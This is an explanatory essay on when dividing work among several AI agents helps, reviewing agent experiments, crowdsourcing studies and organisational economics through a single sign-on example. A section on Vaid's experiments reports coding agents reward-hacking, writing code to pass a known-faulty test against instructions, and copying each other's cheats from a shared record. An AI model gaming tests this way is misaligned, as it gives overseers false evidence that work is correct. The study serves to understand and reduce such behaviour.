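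| Number of parts | Success if the parts always fit | Success with a 2% risk at each boundary |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 92% | 85% |
| 10 | 96% | 80% |
| 20 | 98% | 67% |

With these numbers, four or five parts are best, and twenty are worse than not dividing at all. A developer usually won't know the risk of a mismatch, which will be much higher at some boundaries than at others.

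### One tax task, divided four ways

Most comparisons of one agent with several also change the tools, the prompts or the model. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, changed only how the task was divided. The task was to work out value added tax on sales within and between countries, under simplified rules modelled on the EU's. It takes five decisions, with later ones depending on earlier ones: what kind of goods or services are being sold, which country's rules apply, what the rate is, whether an exemption applies, and whether the supplier or the customer must account for the tax.

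Each arrangement handled the same 40 invented cases five times, with the same model (a cheaper one), tools, checks and orchestrator. The orchestrator was an ordinary program that requested a retry when a record failed a check.

| Agents | How they shared the five decisions | Accuracy | Tokens per case |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | All five together | 72% | 11,317 |
| 2 | Type and country; rate, exemption and who pays | 83% | 14,590 |
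| 3 | Type; country; rate, exemption and who pays | 83% | 13,591 |
| 5 | One decision each | 77% | 15,845 |

Accuracy rises and then falls as the task is divided among more agents, as in the calculation with imperfect boundaries, but 40 cases are too few to establish this pattern. Before seeing the results, Santos decided that an intermediate division would count as best only if it clearly beat both extremes. The two-agent version beat the single agent by 11 points (95% interval 1 to 21) and the five-agent version by 6 points (−0.5 to 12.5). Because the second interval includes zero, the two-agent version narrowly failed this test. The 11-point lead was also not statistically significant after correcting for the number of planned comparisons. Santos estimates that about 90 cases would be needed to test differences of this size properly.

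When one agent did everything, 23 of its 56 wrong answers first went wrong at the choice of country. With five agents, 39 of 46 first went wrong at the last decision, where an agent had to reconcile records that other agents had produced. The two-agent and three-agent versions each made 34 errors. Both left the last three decisions to one agent, and the only difference was that the three-agent version split the first two decisions between two agents. This suggests that where a task is divided matters more than the number of agents.

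The divided versions also used more tokens, so the extra text might have helped instead of the division. To test this, Santos gave a lone agent, working without the orchestrator, a longer prompt with worked examples, which brought its token use close to the two-agent version's. It scored 76.5%, 6.5 points below the two-agent version (the interval runs from 16.5 points lower to 2.5 points higher). Under a rule set in advance, Santos therefore reports that extra tokens could explain the two-agent version's advantage. They don't seem to be the main explanation, since the longer prompt improved the lone agent's accuracy by only one point.

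### A false record that looked right

Santos also introduced faults on purpose. Tool failures did little harm however the task was divided, because the orchestrator tried again. False records did much more harm. In each case, Santos replaced one decision with a wrong one that had the correct format and cited a plausible rule. Accuracy fell by 31.5 points with one agent, 48.5 with two or three, and 46 with five. The five-agent version had the lowest accuracy after this change, at 31%, compared with 40.5% for one agent.

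Around nine in ten of these runs still passed the orchestrator's checks, and most of those that passed gave wrong answers, which a person relying on the checks would have accepted. The orchestrator had the false record replaced in about 78% of cases, but the replacement could also be wrong, and later agents had often already used the original. The experiment measures how much damage a false record does but doesn't measure how often agents produce one.

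Santos's first version of the experiment contained an accidental fault of the same general kind. The specification didn't give the invoice amounts to the agent that had to calculate the tax, so it received them only if an earlier agent happened to repeat them. Santos noticed, corrected the specification and ran the main experiment again. A developer who divides her own feature into five parts can easily make the same mistake, and she may have no table of correct answers to check the results against.

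One result supports leaving the task whole. When Santos forced an agent to time out partway and start again, the one-agent version's accuracy rose from 72% to 88%, higher than any divided version, but it used about 2.9 times as many tokens as usual. Santos attributes the gain to the restart, which led the orchestrator to collect several complete attempts and keep one that passed the checks. Nobody predicted this result, so it needs repeating, but it suggests that retrying the whole task can work as well as dividing it.

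### Solving every step and failing the problem

An agent may have every part of a solution and still fail to combine them. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a method called OracleLadder. A strong model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, wrote a roadmap of intermediate steps for each of 354 maths problems, with answers that a program could check. Six other models then tried each problem with no help, with the roadmap, and with the roadmap plus the answer to every listed step. They also tried each step on its own. They had eight attempts each time, and one correct attempt counted as success.

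On 33–48% of the problems (depending on the model), models solved every tested step separately but never solved the whole problem, even when given the answers to all the steps. After a review by another model removed apparent grading errors, 24–37% remained. On one problem, Qwen3-8B solved both steps in all eight attempts but failed the whole problem all eight times, even when given both answers. With the same help, gpt-oss-20b solved it in six of eight attempts.

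These percentages don't measure how common such failures are in general, because the researchers selected problems that a small model failed eight times even though it could solve each step at least once. Among 73 problems from two other sources, chosen without regard to the steps, they found only one such failure, mostly because the model could rarely solve all the steps. "Every step" also excludes the final one, which combines the others, because showing or testing it would have given away the answer. All six models are far weaker than the best agents of late 2026.

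Bad divisions caused more failures than an inability to combine good ones. Two of the researchers examined 100 problems that one model never solved. In 50, the roadmap left out a necessary step. In 26, the reference answer was faulty, and only 18 were failures to combine the steps. When the researchers ran those 18 again, the model solved 11 of them at least once. A missing step is a particular problem for someone delegating work, because every listed part can pass its check while the whole task still fails.

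Wang and colleagues also varied how finely each problem was divided, which made practically no difference. For each of 33 problems, GPT-5.4 wrote one roadmap with two steps and another with about eight. gpt-oss-20b solved 11 problems with the two-step roadmaps and 10 with the longer ones. When it was also given the answers to the steps, it solved 13 and 12, respectively.

The roadmap's content mattered much more. On 38 problems from AIME, an American maths competition, Qwen3-8B solved 2 unaided, 5 with general advice to break the problem down, 5 with a roadmap for a different problem, and 17 with the right roadmap. Telling an agent to divide a task is therefore much less useful than showing it how to divide that task.

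The researchers tried the same method on ten programming problems. Qwen3-8B's code passed the tests in 6.5% of attempts without help and 41.2% with a plan listing the smaller functions to write. When the model also received working code for those functions, it passed in 88.8% of attempts and solved every problem at least once, so no problem counted as a failure to combine working parts. However, the functions were known to fit together, because the researchers had started with 31 problems and kept only those for which another model had produced both working functions and a complete program that passed the tests. Developers don't have that guarantee before they start work. On one problem, the model did worse with the finished functions, passing in two of eight attempts compared with seven of eight with the plan alone.

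### Taking the division out of a working system

In *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026) measured the value of division by removing it from a system that operates Android phones. In the full system, one agent breaks the user's request into subgoals and another keeps track of them. Three more read the screen, decide what to do and carry out the decision. On 90 tasks from AndroidWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs in phone apps, the full system succeeded 79.4% of the time, compared with 53.3% for a single agent with almost all the same safeguards.

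The single agent scored 26.1 points lower than the full system, with an interval from 16.7 to 35.6, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The single agent also lacked a detector for repeated actions, but removing only the detector from the full system had no significant effect. Five of the eight authors work for Minitap, which makes the system. They later raised its success rate to 98% through other changes and did not repeat the comparison.

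The experiment removes the list of subgoals and the separation of roles at the same time. Favreau and colleagues' analysis of 105 failures by a simpler single agent gives some clues about how these help. They attribute 20 failures to repeating an action that kept failing and 10 to losing track of completed steps. A separate planner and tracker could plausibly prevent both. Agents other than the decision-maker don't need to be especially capable. Giving them all a small, cheap model made no measurable difference, but giving the decision-maker one as well cut the success rate to 10%.

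Dividing the task did not improve the score on a second benchmark, where most tasks are short, involving only a few actions on one screen, and the agent has little to keep track of. The undivided version scored 78.2% and the divided one 70.2%. That gap could be chance, but the divided version also cost more, at $0.63 per task instead of $0.38.

The evidence from coding is weaker. *LAGO* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which a lead agent divides each task, assigns the subtasks to specialised agents, and saves the successful ones in a library for later use. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real GitHub issues, the full system solved 30, the version without decomposition 26, and the version without the library 24. With so few tasks, each result has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the four-task difference (8 points) is weak evidence that decomposition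 helped.

A single agent using DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 34% of 50 tasks from the harder SWE-Bench Pro, and the full system with the same model solved 50%. The full system has a library and extra verification as well as decomposition, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the task.

In a narrower and more useful comparison, Wu and colleagues kept DeepSeek for the coding and changed only the model that divided the tasks. With a small Qwen model dividing them, the system solved 34%, no more than the single agent. After Qwen was trained on examples of good divisions, the system solved 40%. It solved five tasks it had previously failed, mostly ones where the untrained model had skipped verification or merged separate concerns into one broad subtask. It also failed two tasks it had previously solved, because the subtasks were now so narrow that the agents missed unusual cases.

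### Which tasks gain from several agents

The phone and coding results suggest that the benefit depends on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, using six benchmarks and nine models, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In one, the agents worked separately and a program joined their results. In the others, the agents discussed the task as equals, reported to an orchestrator, or did both. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent, so each member had less to work with.

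The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the range of relative changes across the four kinds of team. For example, a change of +81% for financial analysis means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Kind of task | Single agent | Change with a team |
|---|---:|---:|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
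| Command-line work | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing GitHub issues | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

Financial analysis divides naturally. One agent can read the news about a merger while another reads the company's official filings and a third looks at its operations, and an orchestrator can combine their findings. Crafting an item in Minecraft doesn't divide naturally. A single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials into place and crafts the item. In one team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and only the third did anything necessary. Their messages to each other used tokens that a single agent could have used for the task.

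Every kind of team did slightly worse than a single agent at fixing GitHub issues. Each result used only 20 issues, so the small losses are uncertain, but they give developers no reason to expect a large gain from a team. Averaged over all six benchmarks, teams lowered performance by 0.3%, but this average obscures the differences between benchmarks. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* notes in its literature review that gains can level off or reverse as the number of agents grows.

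Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents starts to hurt once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The check-and-retry calculation suggests why. If failures are retried once, dividing a task with a 50% chance of success into ten checked parts raises the chance of success from 75% to 96%, so dividing still helps if combining the parts fails up to about a fifth of the time. For a task with a 90% chance, dividing raises it only from 99% to 99.9%, and a 1% chance of failure in combining the parts cancels the gain. Dividing the same task should therefore become less useful as agents improve.

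The 45% threshold is only a rough guide. One kind of team did better than the single agent on office tasks, even though the single agent scored well above 45% there. On command-line work, the single agent scored below 45%, yet teams gained almost nothing. The researchers' full statistical model correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations held back for testing, but it explained only 37% of the variation in success.

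They found that teams whose members worked without contact "amplified" errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with an orchestrator. These numbers estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, not how many more tasks failed. Teams typically failed tasks only 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent did.

Kim and colleagues classified errors using a scheme by Cemri and colleagues (2025), who had identified 14 ways in which multi-agent systems fail. The scheme groups these into specification faults, misalignment between agents, and verification faults. In a single sign-on feature, a specification fault would be failing to tell the agent that some employees share an email address. Misalignment would be one agent identifying people by a permanent ID and another by email. A verification fault would be a test that accepts any matching address. Only misalignment requires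 more than one agent, so giving the whole feature to a single agent would not remove the other two faults.

### When agents copy each other's cheating

The calculation also assumed that parts fail independently, but agents that can read each other's work may copy each other's faults. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents received programming problems that each included one faulty test, which correct code would fail. An agent could pass only by writing code that produced the test's wrong answer, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it.

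When agents using GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, the agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which labelled each piece as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Results differed considerably between models. One accepted cheat raised the rate for GPT-5.6 Terra from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

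Rejecting the cheats didn't stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Nearly all the cheats were labelled as rejected in the record, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them there went on to cheat. The record may have encouraged cheating partly by making it seem allowed and partly by showing agents how to do it, since it included code that passed.

Copying weakens the case for retries, because an agent that can read the failed attempt may repeat its fault. It doesn't change the chance that all ten parts are right the first time, since one bad part already makes the whole task fail. In Vaid's experiment, 34% of agents cheated after seeing a rejected cheat. If retries of the developer's ten parts failed at that rate instead of 6.7%, the overall success rate would fall from 96% to 79%. This is only an illustration, because the agents in the experiment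 weren't retrying their own work. Retries also don't help when the test itself is wrong, as it was here, because a cheat passes and nobody orders a retry.

The experiments also suggest that warnings from honest agents and handing work to a fresh agent can reduce cheating. In teams with one cheating member, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one warning from an honest agent, and 2 did after two. Warnings were much less effective once the record had marked a cheat as accepted. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% among agents that had started with an empty record.

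An orchestrator can encourage cheating unintentionally. 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 agents working in teams without that instruction. Neither group had any earlier cheats to copy. Many coding systems accept code that passes the visible tests, so agents may infer the rule even if nobody states it.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every problem had a faulty test, so the results don't show how often cheating begins in ordinary work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated on one problem, compared with 2% of the others, but on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

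### Choosing where to divide

Dividing a task is most likely to help when an agent usually fails the whole task, the parts share few decisions, and a check on each part catches most errors. The puzzle that MAKER solved in a million steps had all three properties. Financial analysis had the first two. Fixing an ordinary GitHub issue often has none of them, because current agents fix many of these issues on their own and a fix in one file depends on what the other files do.

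The developer can safely give the signature check for single sign-on to a separate agent, because it shares little with the rest of the feature and has a strong test. The account matching, the sessions and the administrator's page all depend on how the application identifies a person. Keeping those three with one agent avoids the conflicting decisions that Yan warned about, and resembles the divisions that did best in Santos's experiment. If she separates them, she should choose the identifier first and tell every agent what it is.

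Her checks also have to cover the records' content. Suppose the agent working on the provider settings wrongly records that a provider has verified its users' email addresses. The record has the right format, so the agent matching accounts will probably trust it, and the mistake will carry over into everything built afterwards. A program that checks only the format won't detect it. None of these experiments tested whether a person reading the same records would notice.

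She could also leave the feature whole and have the agent build it more than once. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success and a check catches every error, the chance of success within five attempts is 97%. That is slightly better than with ten separately checked parts and one retry each. The agent would do about 1.8 times as much work on average as it would with the ten parts, but there would be no separate parts that could fail to fit together. This works only if the failures are partly due to chance and her tests of the finished feature include a login with an unverified email address.

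## What happened when people divided work among people

Before language models could do this kind of work, researchers divided it among people hired online, usually strangers paid a few cents for a few minutes' work. Like today's agents, these workers saw only part of the job, knew little about it beyond their instructions, and produced work of very uneven quality. But they also got tired, lost their place and wanted to be paid, so only some of what researchers learned about them applies to AI agents.

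### The same task, whole and in pieces

In *Break It Down*, Cheng, Teevan and colleagues (2015) gave 110 people in the United States one of three tasks. Forty-two people added up ten prices on a receipt, 28 sorted seven lines of numbers by how many odd numbers each contained, and 40 transcribed about 30 seconds of an audiobook. Each person did their task four times in random order, whole and in pieces, each both with and without interruptions. In the divided version of the receipt task, people saw one price at a time and typed a new running total. Sorting became a series of comparisons between two lines, and the recording became five short clips.

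People made fewer errors when the tasks came in pieces. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the chance of a wrong total on the receipt was about 10% for the whole task and 5% for the pieces, though the estimate for this one task is imprecise. The pieces generally took longer. The whole receipt task took about 55 seconds, and dividing it added 42 seconds according to the paper's text, or 19 according to its table. Transcription took about as long either way, probably because people were already dividing it themselves by pausing the recording. On average, 77% of participants found the pieces easier.

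In the interrupted versions, people had to stop eight times to solve a sum that appeared on the screen. Even excluding the time spent on the sums, the interruptions slowed work on the whole tasks but hardly slowed work on the pieces. This difference was only weakly significant (p < 0.10), and the interruptions had no clear effect on errors in either format.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that dividing the tasks reduced errors because people wrote down intermediate results instead of keeping them in their heads. Writing down intermediate results might also help an agent. But the same person did all the pieces of each task, so nobody had to understand anyone else's work, and the pieces fitted together automatically. The tasks were also tiny, and each had a known right answer.

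Cai, Iqbal and Teevan (2016) found in *Chain Reactions* that people completed simple writing tasks faster when the previous task was of the same type.

### Finding, fixing and voting

Most useful work has no single right answer, and people hired online often did such work badly. *Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) describes an add-in for Microsoft Word that sent paragraphs to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to be shortened or proofread. Roughly 30% of the results on open-ended tasks like these were poor. Some workers did as little as possible, such as one who corrected a single character in a paragraph full of errors. Others did too much, and one replaced an adjective with a list of ten. Workers also added mistakes, such as changing a text to describe the novel *Of Mice and Men* as a film.

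The researchers' solution was a procedure called Find-Fix-Verify, which divides the editing into three stages done by different people. To shorten a paragraph:

1. Ten workers each mark phrases that could be shorter, and the program keeps those that at least 20% of them marked.
2. Five workers rewrite each phrase. They can see the whole paragraph but can edit only that phrase.
3. Five new workers vote to remove rewrites that contain bad grammar or change the meaning.

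Bernstein and colleagues separated finding problems from fixing them because a lazy worker who does both will choose the easiest problem and ignore the rest. Limiting each edit to one phrase also restrains workers who do too much. The people who fix a phrase can't vote on it, so nobody approves their own work.

The procedure cut five sample texts to between 78% and 90% of their original length, at an average cost of $1.41 per paragraph. Of 126 suggested rewrites, 37 were ungrammatical. The voters caught only 19 of these and wrongly rejected 15 of the 89 good ones, so voting reduced the share of bad rewrites from 29% to 20%. On a separate proofreading test, the system caught 33 of 49 errors and fixed 29. It sometimes missed a minor error because people focused on a more obvious one in the same phrase.

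Some errors came from dividing the work. In one technical sentence, two workers each shortened one of two parallel phrases. One cut the explanation in brackets and the other cut the main phrase, so the phrases no longer matched. Each edit was reasonable on its own, and neither worker could have known what the other would do. More careful workers would have had the same problem, which also arises when two agents choose different ways to identify a user.

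### When the plan has to change

In Soylent, the researchers decided how to divide the work, whereas in *Collaboratively Crowdsourcing Workflows with Turkomatic* (Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann, 2012), the workers did. A worker who thought a task was too big for its price split it into smaller ones, which other workers could do or split again. Further workers combined the results. The workers had partial success when they planned without the person who wanted the work, but the results were substantially better when that person could watch the plan develop and correct it. A developer whose orchestrator divides single sign-on into twenty subtasks could similarly review the list before any agent starts.

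A fixed plan can save a lot of time when the work goes roughly as expected. In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues (2014) organised paid experts into teams with a set sequence of tasks and handoffs. In one experiment, 22 experts in six teams took a rough sketch of a product through interface design, user research and web development. Teams with a planned sequence needed 13 hours of work on average, while teams that organised themselves needed almost 24. Six teams are too few for a precise estimate, but even the slowest planned team used fewer hours than the fastest self-managed one.

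In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine (2017) used chat logs, surveys and finished work to study online teams doing complex web development. Fixed plans helped people coordinate but often stopped them from changing course. According to student notes on the research, 1Cademy's *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting* (2021), workers sometimes saw a better option but couldn't pursue it because each step had a fixed place in the sequence. The plan also encouraged people to think about their own step rather than the final product. Teams organised by role could discuss a problem and change their approach together.

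The agent building the administrator's page for single sign-on might discover that some login providers don't send a permanent ID. The rule for matching accounts would then have to change, but another agent has already finished that part and its tests pass. An agent told only to build the page will probably work around the problem. This doesn't depend on fatigue or lack of motivation, so the finding should apply to any system with a fixed plan. The solution could be easier for agents, because redoing an earlier part may take minutes and nobody has to be rehired.

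The remedies the researchers suggest also seem practical for agents. 1Cademy's *Supporting Adaptation in Existing Crowdsourcing Platforms* (2021) lists a panic button for workers who think the plan is wrong, the right to send work back to an earlier stage, a project manager who responds to both, and an explanation of the whole plan and its assumptions. The explanation is the easiest to copy, since a developer can give every agent the full plan.

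Another remedy for people is to keep a team together. Salehi, McCabe and colleagues (2016) found that online workers who already knew each other did about twice as well as strangers on a collaborative task. The equivalent for agents is unclear. They may share a model, but they usually remember nothing of earlier projects unless someone gives them a record.

### Solving a problem you can't see

Factored cognition is the idea that people or AI models can solve a hard problem by repeatedly splitting it into parts, each of which someone can solve without knowing the whole problem. This is stricter than ordinary teamwork, where everyone at least knows what the team is trying to do.

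*Solving Math Problems by Relay* describes a test from late 2018. Each person worked on a programming problem for ten minutes, then passed the code and notes to someone who hadn't seen the problem before. The groups solved some of the problems but were less efficient than one person working alone. One participant sometimes received a ten-page document with no clear next step and spent all ten minutes reading. This participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Finding a bug was harder to turn into a separate job because it often required understanding both the problem and the code. One of the organisers later said the experiment supported few conclusions, since the groups' difficulties could have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

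Ought, the nonprofit that did most to develop factored cognition, soon changed its approach. Its *What we do and why* (2019) explains that dividing any interesting task required an enormous number of parts. Checking an answer is also often easier than producing it, as with a Sudoku puzzle. The researchers therefore switched from dividing the task itself to dividing the work of checking an answer.

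In Ought's new experiments, a judge had to decide what a critic thought of an album but could read no more than 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One gave an honest answer and the other a wrong but plausible one. The judge could ask up to six questions, and both experts answered each one, again one honestly and the other dishonestly. A different judge then had to decide which of those answers to trust, and could ask more questions to do so. By late 2019, Ought had not shown that this worked reliably. One case was still unfinished after two months, 42 questions and 195 assignments done by 22 people.

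A simpler experiment gave clearer results. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), an expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims, and each of those with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge then saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The system accepted the original claim only if every step passed.

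Of the 49 arguments, 24 were for true claims and 25 for false ones. People who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the best settings for the full arguments, the system accepted 11 claims, of which 10 were true, but it rejected the other 14 true claims. The researchers chose these settings after seeing the results, and other settings did much worse. Under one reasonable alternative, only 60% of the accepted claims were true. Judges often gave very different answers about the same step, and they tended to believe claims, even false ones.

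The researchers examined nine false claims that passed under a more lenient setting. In eight of them, the judges had failed to notice that essential evidence was missing. One claim was that a critic was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting steps established that the critic had discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. They didn't show that the politics were the reason for the excitement, and the critic actually cared about the film's artistic approach to history. The second expert couldn't point this out because no quotation from the review said it directly.

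When people check a whole by checking its parts, an omission like this is more dangerous than a mistake, because no judge receives the missing step to examine. The missing steps in OracleLadder's roadmaps caused the same problem. To notice an omission, someone has to compare the complete list of parts with the purpose of the work, which requires seeing the whole.

The strict rule that every step must pass also becomes harder to satisfy as the number of steps grows. The arguments averaged 4.2 steps, and 10 of the 24 true ones passed. If the judges assessed each step independently, a sound step passed about 81% of the time. At that rate, a sound 20-step argument would pass less than 2% of the time. Programs that check work may reject correct parts much less often than these judges did, but a developer who replaces tests with human or AI judges should expect more false alarms as she divides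 the work more finely.

### Who decides, and who knows

These experiments mostly took for granted who made the decisions. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, asked when a manager should let a subordinate decide. In their model, both can investigate which option is best. If the manager keeps the decision, she can overrule the subordinate whenever she knows better, so he has less reason to investigate. Letting him decide makes him investigate more, but he may choose what suits him rather than her.

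Suppose a company needs a new supplier, and the best one would be worth $100 to it. The manager finds the best supplier half the time. The employee's favourite is the best one for the company 70% of the time and worth nothing to the company otherwise. If the manager can overrule him, he searches less, because half of his searching would be wasted, and he finds his favourite only 40% of the time. If he makes the choice, he searches harder and finds it 80% of the time.

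The manager gains an average of $64 if she keeps the decision, with $50 coming from her own searches and $14 from the employee's. She gains slightly more, $66, if she delegates it, with $56 coming from his choices and $10 from her own when he finds nothing. But if the employee's favourite were right for the company only half the time, she would gain $60 by keeping the decision and $50 by delegating it.

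The benefit to initiative depends on human motivation. An AI agent has no obvious reason to investigate less because someone might overrule it, so a developer who gives it the final decision probably gains little effort, though she may save herself time. She still loses control, and the agent can make the wrong choice simply because it misunderstood what she wanted.

The manager's side of the model applies better to AI agents, because the developer using them is still a person. In the example where the manager keeps the decision, if the employee finds a favourite supplier 40% of the time, finding the best supplier herself is worth $72 more to her than relying on him. If he finds one 80% of the time, it is worth only $44 more. A more capable agent therefore gives its user less reason to investigate herself, even if it still chooses badly in 30% of cases.

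Aghion and Tirole also distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to whoever has the information. A developer who approves thirty files she hasn't read keeps her formal authority, but the agent has in effect made the decision. In the model, real authority moves to subordinates when managers have too much to oversee or decisions are urgent. Both conditions seem likely when one person supervises several fast agents.

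### Rewarding what can be measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) considers workers who have several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. Paying more for the measurable duties can worsen the overall result, because workers take time and attention away from the others. For instance, teachers paid according to test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

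Suppose a programmer on a fixed salary spends four hours a day fixing reported bugs and four checking code for security problems. If an hour of fixing bugs is worth $50 to his employer and an hour of security work $80, his day's work is worth $520. The employer can count fixed bugs but can't tell how carefully he checks for security problems, so it offers him $10 per bug. He fixes one an hour and now spends all eight hours on bugs. He fixes twice as many as before, but his day's work is worth only $400, and the employer owes him an $80 bonus.

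Developers train AI agents partly by rewarding code that passes automated tests. This training could have much the same effect as the programmer's bonus, by teaching agents to satisfy whatever someone measures. Instructions can have a similar effect without further training. Vaid's agents, which have no human need for money or rest, cheated more often when they were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

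The comparison is limited because the programmer has only eight hours, whereas a developer can often pay for an agent to work longer and do both jobs. But the developer has to ask for the second job and have some way of judging it, since an agent might stop once the tests pass. This is a particular risk with contract-first decomposition, because a part with a precise check can still leave out something important.

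Holmström and Milgrom suggest putting duties that are easy to measure in one job and duties that are hard to measure in another, so that employers can reward the first strongly without drawing effort away from the second. That gives the developer another reason to separate the signature check from the account-matching rules, and to emphasise unusual cases and open questions in the second agent's instructions instead of passing tests.

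### Agents aren't a crowd of strangers

*Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) reviewed 107 papers and adapted several procedures for human workers, including Soylent's method of shortening text, into sequences of language model calls. Many of the practical obstacles are much smaller with models. Soylent's users typically waited a total of 18.5 minutes for workers to accept the jobs, while a model can start at once. An agent can also read ten pages of notes in seconds, which avoids much of the delay that slowed the relay players, but it may still not understand why the previous agent chose one approach over another.

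Voting is less certain to work with AI agents. Five strangers on Mechanical Turk differed in education, habits and interest, so they often made different mistakes, but copies of one model can make the same mistake, as they did on Checkers Jumping. Five matching votes in Find-Fix-Verify are therefore weaker evidence when they come from agents running the same model.

People originally separated finding problems from fixing them because some workers wanted to be paid for doing as little as possible. Agents don't have that motive, but they can still fix the most obvious problem and stop, so the separation may help with them too. This would be fairly easy to test by giving identical agents the same faulty code and asking half of them to list every problem before anyone fixes one.

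The effects of interruption in *Break It Down* depend on human memory, so they are not a direct reason to give an agent smaller tasks. They could still matter to the person supervising the agent. A developer who reviews agents' work between her own tasks keeps losing her place, and may find it easier to return to a short review than a long one.

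## How much failure comes from unclear instructions?

The relay players and online workers often struggled because they lacked information, which can happen on a job of any size. An agent told only to "add single sign-on" has the same problem, because the instruction leaves out at least four kinds of information.

The agent may not know the goal, such as whether work logins should replace passwords or exist alongside them. It may lack context and not know, for example, that some employees share an email address. Without limits, it may try the feature on live customer accounts. Without a test of completion, it may stop after one successful login without trying an address that the provider hasn't verified.

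The developer may discover these gaps at different times. She will probably notice a mistaken goal as soon as she tries her old password. She may not notice missing context until two employees end up in the same account, and a missing limit can lead to damage before she reviews anything. A missing test of completion affects oversight as well as reliability, because she also has no agreed way to tell whether the feature is finished.

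### Removing details from the same task

Vague tasks may also be harder, so the best evidence comes from experiments that change only the instructions and keep the task and its tests the same.

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o summarise each of the 500 GitHub issues in SWE-bench Verified so that the general problem was clear but important details were missing. Agents received either the full issue, the summary alone, or the summary and a chance to question a simulated user who had the full issue. All six models solved significantly more issues when they could ask questions than with the summary alone, and the largest increase was 74%. They did better still with the full issue. When they could ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 achieved 89% of its success rate with the full issue, and Llama 3.1 70B achieved 54% of its own.

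The summaries left out more detail than the vague issues people usually write, so unclear instructions may do less harm in ordinary work. But some models may have been trained on these well-known issues and recalled the missing details, which would make leaving them out look less harmful than it is.

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and removed only one or two pieces of information from each task, choosing ones that seemed important and hard to guess. The table shows its results for 100 altered versions of 75 coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

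| Model | Full instructions | Details removed | Details removed, questions allowed | Runs in which the agent asked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 69% | 73% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 recovered the whole loss by asking questions. The other three rarely or never asked, and recovered little or nothing. The researchers deliberately included 35 versions in which agents could reliably work out the missing detail, so the average loss depends partly on that choice.

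The kind of missing detail also mattered. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark in which agents use outside tools and data sources, Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 40% of tasks when the missing detail concerned the goal, a limit, or where to find the data. It solved 92% when only background context was missing, although there seem to have been only about a dozen such tasks. Context is presumably easier to recover when an agent can search for it, but searching wouldn't reveal that employees share email addresses, because nobody has written that down.

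Mentioning a detail vaguely can be worse than leaving it out. In a smaller comparison, Pu and colleagues found that phrases such as "the file" or "an appropriate color" often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions, whereas leaving the detail out entirely might prompt them to ask. "Match users in the usual way" could therefore be riskier than not mentioning matching at all.

OpenAI found a similar effect outside software. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals in 44 occupations to write tasks based on their own work, which took an expert seven hours on average. Other professionals then compared the models' work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert on 47.6% of tasks when the prompts supplied the full context. Performance fell when the researchers gave models less context.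 They point out that in real jobs it often takes effort to work out what the task is. GDPval's main results therefore measure how well models do after someone has defined the task.

### Whether agents ask or guess

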